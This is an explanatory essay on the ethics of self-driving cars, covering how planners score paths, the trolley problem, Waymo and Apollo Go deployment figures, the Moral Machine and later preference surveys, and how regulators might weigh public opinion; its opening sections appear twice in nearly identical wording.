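# Reconciling public preferences and official judgements on the ethics of self-driving cars

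## What self-driving cars decide, and who sets the rules

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, performs the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under defined conditions. Self-driving cars now carry paying passengers in the United States, China and the Gulf. They can still crash, and in a crash there may be no manoeuvre that spares everyone. Far more often, a car's ordinary driving makes one road user slightly safer by putting another at more risk. How the car should behave in either case is an ethical question. It is also a question for public regulation, because somebody has to write the software before the car goes on the road. Researchers have asked millions of people versions of this question. Legislators, expert commissions and courts have also set out rules and principles, which do not always match what the public wants.

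### How the software picks a path

A self-driving car repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supply raw measurements. Perception software turns these into a list of objects, such as a truck on the left and a probable cyclist on the right, each with a position, a speed and a degree of confidence. Prediction software then estimates where each object might go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each, since the cyclist will most likely ride straight on but may swerve round a pothole. Finally, a planner generates many candidate paths for the car, scores them for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. Some newer systems merge these stages into one neural network that learns from recorded driving, but the network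 still has to perform the same tasks.

Scoring the paths requires judgements about harm. To compare a path close to the cyclist with one close to the truck, the planner needs a number for how much one risk counts relative to the other. A human driver has no such number and, in an emergency, acts on reflex. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) argue in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that because people can program cars, a car can do what people would want on reflection, which may differ from what a driver would do on impulse. Designers make this choice months before a crash, and one setting then applies to every car in the fleet.

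A self-driving car makes some trade-off between the safety of cyclists and passengers, even if its engineers never think about or discuss it. Engineers do not set this trade-off by writing out a list of whom to hit. Awad and colleagues point out that these systems are often opaque even to the people who programmed them, and that some keep learning. If one turns out to be biased, it can be unclear whether the bias lies in the decision process or comes from the human behaviour in the training data.

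### From the trolley problem to everyday risk

Philosophers were arguing about such choices decades before anyone could build the cars. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a switch would divert it onto a side track where it would kill one. In Philippa Foot's original version, the trolley's driver makes the choice. The driver will kill someone either way, so two duties not to kill conflict, and Foot thought the driver may choose the lesser harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the choice to a bystander, who would kill one person by turning the trolley but only let five die by doing nothing. On Foot's account, the bystander should not turn it, because the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue. Thomson thought the bystander may turn it, but that it would be wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body, although this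 too would kill one person to save five. She used "the trolley problem" to mean the question of why turning the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is not. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, recounts that no explanation has convinced many philosophers, and that Thomson eventually gave up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley.

In the version for cars, the brakes fail, five pedestrians are crossing, and the only way to miss them is to swerve into a barrier and kill the sole passenger. A dilemma here means a situation in which every available manoeuvre is likely to harm someone. The Moral Machine, an online survey platform, collected about 40 million decisions about such cases. Critics find them far-fetched because the car must be travelling too fast near a crossing, its brakes must fail, and the pedestrians must stand frozen in the road. Real cars also have more than two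 options, and the outcome of each is uncertain. Awad and colleagues accept that such crashes will be extremely rare, but reply that simple cases isolate the principles people hold and that a single real case could do great damage to public trust. They also reply that the same trade-off occurs in a milder form on every street, which I think is the better argument and the one that makes the subject worth a regulator's time.

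## What self-driving cars decide, and who sets the rules

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, does all the driving itself, at least under defined conditions. Such cars now carry passengers in the United States, China and the Gulf. They can still crash, and sometimes no manoeuvre would spare everyone. Far more often, a car's ordinary driving makes one road user slightly safer and another slightly less safe. How the car should behave in either case is an ethical question. It is also a question for public regulation, because somebody has to write the software before the car goes on the road. Researchers have asked millions of people versions of this question. Legislators, expert commissions and courts have their own rules and principles, which do not always match what the public wants.

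### How the software picks a path

A self-driving car runs through the same cycle many times a second. Perception software takes measurements from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It turns them into a list of objects, such as a truck on the left and probably a cyclist on the right, each with a position, a speed and a degree of confidence. Prediction software then estimates where each object might go over the next few seconds, usually as several possibilities with a probability for each. The cyclist, for example, will most likely ride straight on but may swerve round a pothole. Finally, a planner generates many candidate paths for the car, scores them for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. Some newer systems do all of this with one neural network that learns from recorded driving.

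Scoring the possible paths involves judgements about harm. To compare a path that runs close to the cyclist with one that runs close to the truck, the planner needs a number for how much one risk counts against the other. A human driver has no such number and acts on reflex in an emergency. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) argue in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that because people can program cars, a car can do what people would want on reflection, which may differ from what a driver would do on impulse. The car's designers then make the choice months before a crash, and the same setting applies to every car that runs the software.

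Awad and colleagues point out that self-driving systems are often opaque even to the people who programmed them, and that some may keep learning. Their behaviour is not set by an engineer's list of whom to hit. If a system turns out to be biased, it can be unclear whether the bias lies in the decision process or comes from the human behaviour in the training data. But a car still makes some trade-off between the safety of cyclists and passengers, even if nobody considers or discusses it.

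### From the trolley problem to everyday risk

Philosophers were arguing about such choices decades before anyone could build self-driving cars. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a switch would divert it onto a side track where it would kill one. Philippa Foot, who devised the case, gave the choice to the trolley's driver. The driver will kill someone either way, so two duties not to kill conflict, and Foot thought the driver may choose the lesser harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the choice to a bystander, who would kill one person by using the switch but only let five die by doing nothing. On Foot's account, the bystander should not use the switch, because the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue. Thomson thought the bystander may use it, but that it would be wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this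 would also kill one person to save five. Thomson used the term "the trolley problem" for the contrast between these two verdicts. Hölzer (2025) recounts in *Enter Technico* that no explanation of the contrast has convinced many philosophers, and that Thomson eventually gave up the view that the bystander may use the switch.

In the version for cars, the brakes fail, five pedestrians are crossing, and the only way to miss them is to swerve into a barrier and kill the sole passenger. This is a dilemma because every available manoeuvre is likely to harm someone. The Moral Machine, an online survey platform, collected about 40 million decisions about such cases. Critics find them far-fetched because the car must be travelling too fast near a crossing, its brakes must fail, and the pedestrians must stand frozen in the road. Real cars also have more than two options, and the outcome of each is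 uncertain. Awad and colleagues accept that such crashes may be extremely rare, but reply that simple cases isolate the principles people hold, and that a single real crash of this kind could badly damage public trust. Their better reply is that the same trade-off occurs in a less severe form in ordinary traffic.

Their example is a car in a middle lane between a truck and a cyclist. Keeping well away from the truck makes the car's passengers safer but the cyclist less safe, and giving the cyclist more room shifts the risk back towards the truck and the car's passengers. The car almost always passes without anyone being hurt, but over millions of miles, consistently driving slightly closer to one side leads to more injuries and deaths in one group than in another. Risk distribution is how a car's ordinary driving choices divide small chances of harm among road users.

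For each person near the car, the expected harm of a path is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. Adding these products up gives a total, and a planner can minimise that total while paying no attention to who bears it. Awad and colleagues show why that matters with invented figures for conventional cars and two driving programs:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
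|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Both programs lead to the same total number of deaths, but Program A cuts passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%, while Program B cuts them by 99% and 5%. Under B, passengers get nearly all the benefit of the technology. Whether B wrongs cyclists depends on what it is compared with. Cyclists are no worse off under B than on today's roads, and one more of them survives. Compared with A, which was equally available, 14 more cyclists die so that 14 more passengers can live. A company that sells rides to passengers has an obvious commercial reason to lean towards B, and nobody could tell from a single crash that it had done so.

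### Where driverless cars operate, and how safely

In the United States the best-documented service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California it provided about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The Chinese company Baidu had expanded its service, Apollo Go, to 30 cities by October. Apollo Go runs without drivers in Shenzhen and Dubai and is testing in London and Hong Kong, according to Baidu's quarterly results (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

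Each of these cars is limited to an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which it can drive safely. Hölzer warns against the "ODD fallacy" of assuming that a car that drives safely in one domain will do so in others.

The hope is that self-driving cars will remove human error. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose 2025 book on these dilemmas Hölzer reviews, cite a study that found error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in almost 90% of crashes. Waymo's record so far supports this hope. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of about 58. They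 also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Hölzer raises the worry that a system might minimise crashes overall by moving risk from the people in the car to the people around it, as Program B does. Total crash numbers cannot show whether this has happened, but Waymo's figures for different road users give no sign of it. Injury crashes fell by 93% for those involving pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so people outside the car have gained about as much as the average or more. The comparison is rough because Waymo counts crashes by the worst injury to anyone involved and does not report passengers' injuries separately, so nobody can fill in the table above with real numbers. According to Hubbard, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are also driven without a passenger, when there is nobody inside to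 protect or hurt.

The figures cover only surface streets in cities with little snow, and Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for deaths to be tested separately. A low crash rate also does not guarantee that the cars obey every traffic rule. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars over their behaviour around stopped school buses. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo had already issued a software fix, but most of the incidents that prompted the inquiry happened after it. These cases did not involve a dilemma, because the car could have waited, but they show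 how a software fault can cause the same mistake across a whole fleet.

### The public, legislators and judges

Suppose a self-driving car edges away from a truck and hits a cyclist. Three parties may comment on the crash, each addressing a different question.

Researchers ask members of the public what should happen, usually in a hypothetical case with the facts laid out. The answers are stated preferences, which often differ from how people behave, and some critics would rather observe people in driving simulators. Awad and colleagues reply that the behaviour of human drivers is irrelevant, because the aim is to learn what people think best "from the comfort of an armchair". That seems right for deciding how the car should behave, but it leaves open whether people who endorse a rule would buy or ride in a car that follows it.

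Legislators write general rules in advance, without knowing who will be on the road, and those rules have to cover every manufacturer and situations that no survey described. Legislators, regulators and the expert commissions they appoint are the policy-makers in this debate. Germany has already legislated on dilemmas. Elsewhere, much of the work concerns whether a vehicle may go on the road at all. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, petitioned NHTSA and won approval in July 2026, whereas Tesla certified up to 1,000 of its Cybercabs itself and now faces an investigation, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. In 2020, Awad and colleagues granted that it might be too early to regulate dilemmas, but not too early to ask citizens about them. The case for waiting is weaker now that self-driving cars provide hundreds of thousands of rides a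 week in one state.

Judges come after legislators and engineers, and they look at one event. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. A court ruling on such a crash would want to know what the system could detect, how much time it had and whether the law allowed what it did. It would not normally ask which driving policy saves the most lives over a million miles. Unlike legislators and engineers, judges know who the victim was and how the crash turned out.

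If legislators pass no law on the matter, the manufacturer's setting stands until a court rules against it. Unelected engineers therefore become a fourth party in setting the rules.

### Why a rule needs justification and public standing

A rule is legitimate when people have reason to accept it because of how it was made and justified. Legitimacy differs from popularity, since a majority may like a rule that treats some people unfairly or dislike a sound one for years.

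Moral justification matters because preferences can rest on prejudice or on a misreading of the case, and counting them more carefully does not correct these faults. Even if most people would rather have a car hit one sort of person than another, their preference does not by itself justify that choice. The person who bears the risk is entitled to a better reason than having been outvoted.

The public should have a say in these rules because they impose risks on people who never agreed to them. A cyclist beside the car, unlike its passenger, did not choose to be involved. If experts settle the rules among themselves, however good their arguments, they are deciding what dangers strangers must live with. There is also a practical reason to involve the public. Awad and colleagues expect that if the ethics aren't resolved in time, a public backlash will slow the adoption of cars that would save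 lives.

Paulo and Kirchmair therefore look for ways of "accounting for both public morality and traditional moral theory", a passage Hölzer quotes with approval. Scholars disagree about how much weight each should carry. Awad and colleagues, who have done more than most to collect public opinion, would still leave regulating ethical trade-offs to policy experts rather than a referendum. Experts might use public preferences to break a tie, or might reject them and explain why, but either way they first need to know what those preferences are.

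## Measuring what the public wants

Researchers have measured public preferences in several ways, and the answers depend heavily on which options a survey offers. People who have to choose whether a car should save a man or a woman will pick one, even if they would rather the car ignored gender. The largest study of the subject asked its questions this way, and much of the later research has tried to find out which of its results reflect what people want and which come from the format.

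### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016, first in English and later in nine other languages, and spread virally. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report in *The Moral Machine experiment* that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions on the site.

A visitor saw drawings of two possible outcomes of the same crash, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved. In each outcome, one group of one to five characters died and another group survived. The visitor clicked on the outcome they thought was better and went on to the next dilemma. The choice was forced, because the visitor could not answer that the difference between the groups should not matter.

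Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 covered six dimensions, two for each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. In each of these 12, the site also randomly varied three more dimensions: whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The nine dimensions allowed about 26 million possible dilemmas. A conventional survey could handle only two or three dimensions at once, which is why the researchers needed so many respondents.

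### How one dimension is separated from the rest

Each dilemma varied several things at once, so it is hard to tell from a single answer why the respondent chose it. The researchers therefore used conjoint analysis, which estimates the weight of each feature from many choices between bundles of features. Their measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, this is the probability that respondents save the young characters minus the probability that they save the old ones, averaged over everything else that varied.

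To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 200 people each judge a dilemma in which the car must hit either a young pedestrian or an elderly one, and one of the two is crossing against a red light. The young person is crossing legally in half of the dilemmas, and the elderly person is in the other half.

| | Saved the young person | Saved the elderly person |
|---|---|---|
| Young person crossing legally | 90 | 10 |
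| Elderly person crossing legally | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 |

Respondents saved the young person in 150 cases out of 200, a probability of 0.75, and the elderly person with a probability of 0.25. The AMCE for age is the difference, 0.50. In the same answers, respondents saved the lawful pedestrian in 90 + 40 = 130 cases, a probability of 0.65, and the unlawful one with a probability of 0.35, so the AMCE for obeying the law is 0.30. The two effects can be separated because the young person crossed legally as often as illegally. If the survey had used only the dilemmas in the top row, the gap would have been 0.80, with no way to tell how much of it was due to age.

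### The ranking and the three groups of countries

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the worldwide results, which come from 35.2 million of the decisions:

| Preference | AMCE |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
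| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

One of the two groups always survives, so an AMCE of 0.49 for age means that respondents saved the younger group about three times out of four, not that three quarters of people want cars to favour the young. The AMCE would be much the same whether everybody favoured the young three times out of four, or half of the respondents always did so and the other half ignored age. In the second case, half the public would object to a rule favouring children.

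Respondents' backgrounds had little effect on their preferences. Almost 493,000 of them gave their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views, and none of these reversed any preference. For example, both men and women tended to save female characters, though the tendency was stronger among women.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

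- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan and Taiwan, along with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly. All three clusters gave similar weight to obeying the law and to saving pedestrians over passengers. These results compare countries with one another, so a weak preference for the young in the Eastern cluster does not mean that respondents there preferred the old.

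Some of the differences correlate with social conditions. Respondents in countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in countries with greater economic inequality gave more weight to social status. A regulator might reasonably hesitate to write the preference about status into software, since inequality may have partly produced it.

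The sample was large but not representative. According to Valley News' *Self-driving cars will have to decide who should live* (2018), the volunteers were mostly younger men. It also quotes Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, who feared that readers would take the study as instructions for programming a car. But the researchers warned policy-makers not to treat the data as the final word. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of them, later explained that they had included social status and fitness partly to show that "people shouldn't blindly follow our results".

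### Adding an option to treat people equally

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that the forced choice had produced some of the preferences it appeared to measure. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they argue that asking whether a car should kill men or women assumes that it should treat them differently. They imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

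Their first study surveyed 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, in samples chosen to resemble the two populations. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions. In one, respondents had to say which group the car should kill, as in the Moral Machine, but answered a separate question for each dimension. In the other, they could also say that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% of respondents saved women, but 97.9% of those given the extra option chose equal treatment.

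The forced version produced much the same pattern as the Moral Machine, although it used a different sample and simpler questions. The Moral Machine's unrepresentative sample is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its results on gender or status. Better sampling would not have fixed the problem, because respondents still could not have said that they wanted equal treatment.

Unlike the other two answers, the extra option, "treat equally", did not mention killing, so some people may have chosen it because it sounded as if nobody would die. In a second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel, Bigman and Gray reworded it as deciding "who to kill and who to save without considering" the characteristic in question. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

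On some questions, the new wording mattered a good deal. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair give the figures for age and for the number of lives:

| | Saved the favoured group when forced | Chose "treat equally" | Chose "without considering" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old | 96.1% (young) | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More lives or fewer | 99.6% (more) | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The 39.7% in the bottom row is hard to interpret. Somebody who believes every life counts equally might choose "treat equally" and still expect the car to save five people rather than one. The later wording removes most of that ambiguity, which may partly explain why the figure fell by more than half.

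In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. The first used only structural features, such as the number of people at risk and whether the car had to swerve. The second also used personal characteristics such as age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. But this was also a forced choice between two packages. A respondent who wanted cars to protect children, and cared about no other personal characteristic, could vote for that only by also accepting discrimination by gender and status. The result is good evidence that people reject the whole package, but it does not show that 89.9% of them want cars to ignore age.

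### The reply from the Moral Machine team

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accept that the method of measurement can change the answer, but argue that this applies to their critics' results too. They argue that the "treat equally" option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and that fewer people would then have chosen it. Even the milder rewording in the second study cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

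They also argue that Moral Machine users could have expressed a preference for equality. Every dilemma varied at least two dimensions, so somebody who wanted cars to ignore age could have decided on other grounds each time. If millions of people had done this, age would have ranked near the bottom. This is true, but ignoring age would have been hard for somebody playing an online game, who would have had to notice that age was being varied and then make sure that it never decided their answer.

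Their better evidence comes from a previously unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each dimension. On the age slider, one end stood for saving the young and the other for saving the old, and the midpoint meant that age should not count. The site set each slider to match the user's earlier answers, and the user could then move it. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, and the results cover these 585,531 users.

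The most common slider position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, social status, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course versus swerving. Yet the same users had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas. For species, number of lives, age and obeying the law, users mostly left the sliders well to one side.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out a weakness in this method. The sliders started from each person's own earlier choices, and people may not like to contradict themselves. Somebody who had just saved six children in a row would have had to reject those decisions to put the age slider in the middle. This reluctance could explain some of the disagreement with Bigman and Gray, but it was clearly not overwhelming, since users did correct themselves on social status.

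The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. When a survey lets them say so, most people want a car to ignore gender, fitness and social status. The main dispute is about age. The slider users still favoured the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's respondents did not.

### A misprint in the figures on saving more lives

The result on numbers is probably the most useful one for a regulator, because a rule could plausibly take into account how many people are at risk. But the published figures for this result contradict each other. In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair say that 81.6% of people in Bigman and Gray's second study preferred to save more lives and that 17.9% preferred equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary table and found the opposite, with 81.6% preferring equal treatment. If that were right, the book would lose one of its main pieces of evidence.

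Paulo and Kirchmair have the correct figure. In a note to their chapter, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair explain that the table reverses the numbers for fewer against many, and that Bigman confirmed the mistake to them.

The rest of the evidence fits the correction. In the first study, 39.7% chose equal treatment on this question. If the printed table were right, that share would have doubled in the second study, while support for equality fell on age and gender. Bigman and Gray also say that the second study differed substantially from the first only on obeying the law, and they would hardly have said so if opinion on saving more lives had reversed. The Moral Machine team replied that saving more lives was the only question on which equality was not the most popular answer. This also supports the correction, but more weakly, because it fits the first study better than the second, where obeying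 the law was another exception.

About four in five people in this American panel wanted the car to save the greater number, even when they could tell it to ignore numbers.

### What an impartial car should do

The principle "treat people equally" is not specific enough to program. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. Ignoring gender rules out one reason for choosing between them, but engineers still have to decide whether the car should swerve.

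Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) take up this problem in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that what earlier surveys called equality is better described as impartiality, which means leaving personal characteristics out of the decision. An impartial car also needs a decision rule that settles what it does, and several rules would be compatible with impartiality:

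- **Inaction:** the car stays on course, so the woman dies.
- **Random choice:** the woman and the man each have an even chance.
- **Alternation:** the car stays on course in one crash and swerves in the next.
- **Saving the greater number:** this gives no answer here, because one person dies either way.

The rules can lead to very different numbers of deaths. If a car must hit either three people or one, one person dies under the rule of saving the greater number, while an average of two die if the choice is random. Over 100 such crashes, choosing at random would cause about 100 extra deaths to give each group the same chance of survival.

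Sometimes one rule is not enough. In another of their examples, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. Swerving left would kill only the child, swerving right would kill only the mother, and staying on course would kill both. Inaction gives the worst result. Saving the greater number requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine the direction, and a random choice among all three manoeuvres might still kill both. They suggest combining two rules, so that the car first excludes the manoeuvre that kills both and then chooses at random between the other two.

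To find out which rules people prefer, the researchers surveyed 102 people online in November 2023. Each person judged nine scenarios, three for each of three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. In each scenario, the respondent could save one person, save the other, or have the car follow an impartial rule (inaction, random choice or alternation).

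Overall, people chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. They did so in 76% of cases when the rule was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. The authors suggest that inaction appeals to people because it does not involve a deliberate decision to kill someone. Choices varied more with the dilemma than with the rule. People chose impartiality in 90% of cases when the dilemma involved gender, 74% when it involved social status and 41% when it involved age. In the other 59% of age cases, they chose to save the child.

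This result casts doubt on earlier claims that people like random choice for its own sake. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that people were less outraged by a car that killed at random than by one that deliberately killed members of a particular group. The paper suggests that people in De Freitas and Cikara's study liked the impartiality of random choice and had no other impartial option. Its own figures are consistent with this, since inaction is also impartial and was more popular.

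The study has two limits that matter for policy. Participants never chose directly between inaction and random choice, so the ranking of the rules is based on how often each one beat the option of favouring somebody. The sample was also only 102 people, which gives the age figure a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, so the study cannot establish that a majority wants cars to save the child. It does suggest that the 77% support for equal treatment for age in Bigman and Gray's first study is fragile, because far fewer people wanted equal treatment once they learned what it would mean in practice.

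### What representative samples add

*Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger national survey, from Sweden. It analysed 12,815 choices made in spring 2017 by 1,317 people selected to match the Swedish population by sex, age and education.

In the survey's scenario, a self-driving car is travelling at the speed limit when a huge rock falls in front of it. If the car continues, it hits the rock and its passengers die. If it swerves, it kills pedestrians who are crossing the other lane. The number of passengers and the number of pedestrians each ranged from one to five. The researchers asked respondents to judge as impartial spectators, because people who imagine themselves in the scene may answer differently. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions, in which the pedestrians were adults crossing legally, adults crossing against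 a red light, or ten-year-old children crossing legally.

| | Adults crossing legally | Adults crossing on red | Children crossing legally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that saved the pedestrians | 78% | 61% | 89% |
| Choices that saved the larger group | 67% | 66% | 64% |
| People who always saved the larger group | 24% | 23% | 13% |
| People who always saved the pedestrians | 53% | 36% | 66% |

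The second and third rows show why a regulator should be careful about inferring support for a rule from averages. About two thirds of choices saved the larger group, but no more than a quarter of people in any of the groups applied a rule of saving the most lives every time. Many of the other people's choices happened to fit that rule because the pedestrians were the larger group.

The researchers also estimated how people weighed pedestrians' lives against passengers'. When the pedestrians were adults crossing legally, the average respondent gave each pedestrian after the first the same weight as an additional passenger. The first counted for more: the average respondent wanted the car to swerve into one pedestrian only if that would save about four passengers. If the pedestrian was crossing on red, the average respondent was indifferent when swerving would save two passengers. If the pedestrian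 was a child, the number was six, which is an extrapolation because the survey never put more than five people in the car. Philosophers call this kind of view threshold deontology: killing is wrong unless it would save enough lives.

In the Swedish survey, the car could save the pedestrians only by staying on course, so the answers cannot show whether people cared about the pedestrians or objected to swerving. The Moral Machine tested these separately and found a weak preference for saving pedestrians and a weak preference for staying on course. The Swedish preference for saving pedestrians looks much stronger than the Moral Machine results would suggest, possibly because the Swedish pedestrians were in no danger until the car turned towards them.

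This problem does not affect the comparisons between the three groups. The road, the rock and the two manoeuvres stayed the same, so the red light must have caused the fall from 78% to 61%. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair discuss a similar defence of unrealistic trolley cases, which is that the change in people's answers between two cases can be informative even if neither would ever happen.

A more recent Australian survey, reported by Rafiee (2025) in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, described six crashes and explained who was legally at fault in each, which most other surveys leave out. It excluded choices based on age or gender as discriminatory. In five of the six crashes, the most popular answer was to let the car pick at random from the outcomes that could be justified. In the sixth, the car could avoid any deaths by severely injuring a motorcyclist, and most people chose that.

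Rafiee also looked at what people preferred when random choice was not an option. In one crash, the car could hit five pedestrians who were crossing illegally or swerve and kill a cyclist who had done nothing wrong. People preferred to protect the cyclist, putting legal responsibility ahead of the number of lives. This fits the Swedish result. The 81.6% support for saving more lives does not show that people want this in every circumstance, because Bigman and Gray asked only about numbers, with nobody at fault.

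The Australian results on random choice deserve less weight. The published paper does not give the sample size or percentages, so the size of the lead is unknown. The survey also described random choice as an "objective decision system", which sounds much more appealing than leaving who dies to chance.

### What each method can tell a regulator

The methods' results differ most on age. The table shows how often people favoured the young over the old in four versions of the question that named both groups, along with the Moral Machine's rough equivalent.

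| Survey | Alternative to choosing one group | Favoured the young |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | None | About 75% of decisions |
| Bigman and Gray, study 1 | None | 96% |
| Bigman and Gray, study 1 | "Treat equally" | 22% |
| Bigman and Gray, study 2 | Decide "without considering" age | 39% |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | Inaction, random choice or alternation | 59% |

A politician could use this table to claim overwhelming support for protecting children first, or overwhelming opposition to it. Differences between the samples explain some of the variation. But the two rows from Bigman and Gray's first study come from the same pool of people, assigned at random, so the extra answer alone accounts for the fall from 96% to 22%.

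A regulator considering a ban on the use of age in crash decisions should pay most attention to the surveys that let people reject it. The Moral Machine cannot show how many people would support a ban. It is more useful for predicting which crashes will cause public anger, and it suggests that a ban would need a careful public explanation, because many people's first reaction is to save the child. It is also the only one of these studies that can compare opinion across more than a hundred countries, which would matter to anyone drafting an international standard.

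Questions about equal treatment can show which characteristics people want a car to ignore. For gender, fitness and social status, the answers are consistent across different wordings and with the Moral Machine's slider data, so a regulator can rely on them with some confidence. These questions cannot show what people want the car to do instead. To measure that, a survey has to name the rule and describe its consequences, as Paulo and colleagues did in 2025. It also needs a much larger sample than theirs and a direct choice between inaction, random choice and saving the greater number.

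A representative national survey such as the Swedish one is the best guide to opinion in a particular country, but only about the crash it describes. Answers about a car that swerves away from a rock are a poor guide to opinion about one that has lost its brakes, and the Swedish answers changed a good deal when the traffic light in the scenario changed.

Public opinion may also have changed since. Most of this research took place before self-driving taxis were common, and Awad and colleagues expected that preferences might change once the cars had killed identifiable people. They also told their respondents exactly who would die, whereas a real car works with probabilities. None of these surveys covers how a car should divide small risks in ordinary traffic, so a regulator deciding how much room a car should leave between a cyclist on one side and a truck on the other would need to ask the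 public a different question.

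## Checking whether stated preferences are stable and impartial

Before relying on a survey, a regulator needs to know how easily the answers could have been different. People may approve of a rule only because they picture somebody else in the car, or because they had five seconds to answer. Researchers have looked for such effects by changing one feature of the question at a time. A preference is stable if it stays the same when the question changes in ways that make no moral difference, and impartial if the respondent would give the same answer whichever person in the crash they might be. Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP), a procedure for testing public preferences against ethical theories, depends on these checks.

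### Approving of a car without wanting to buy it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 participants in the United States, conducted in 2015. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose as the car could save more people. When respondents imagined a relative in the car with them, they approved less, but their average rating of the sacrifice stayed above the middle of the scale.

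Respondents' answers changed when they were asked about buying a car. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In another survey, respondents divided 100 points among several programs. The program that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car to buy themselves.

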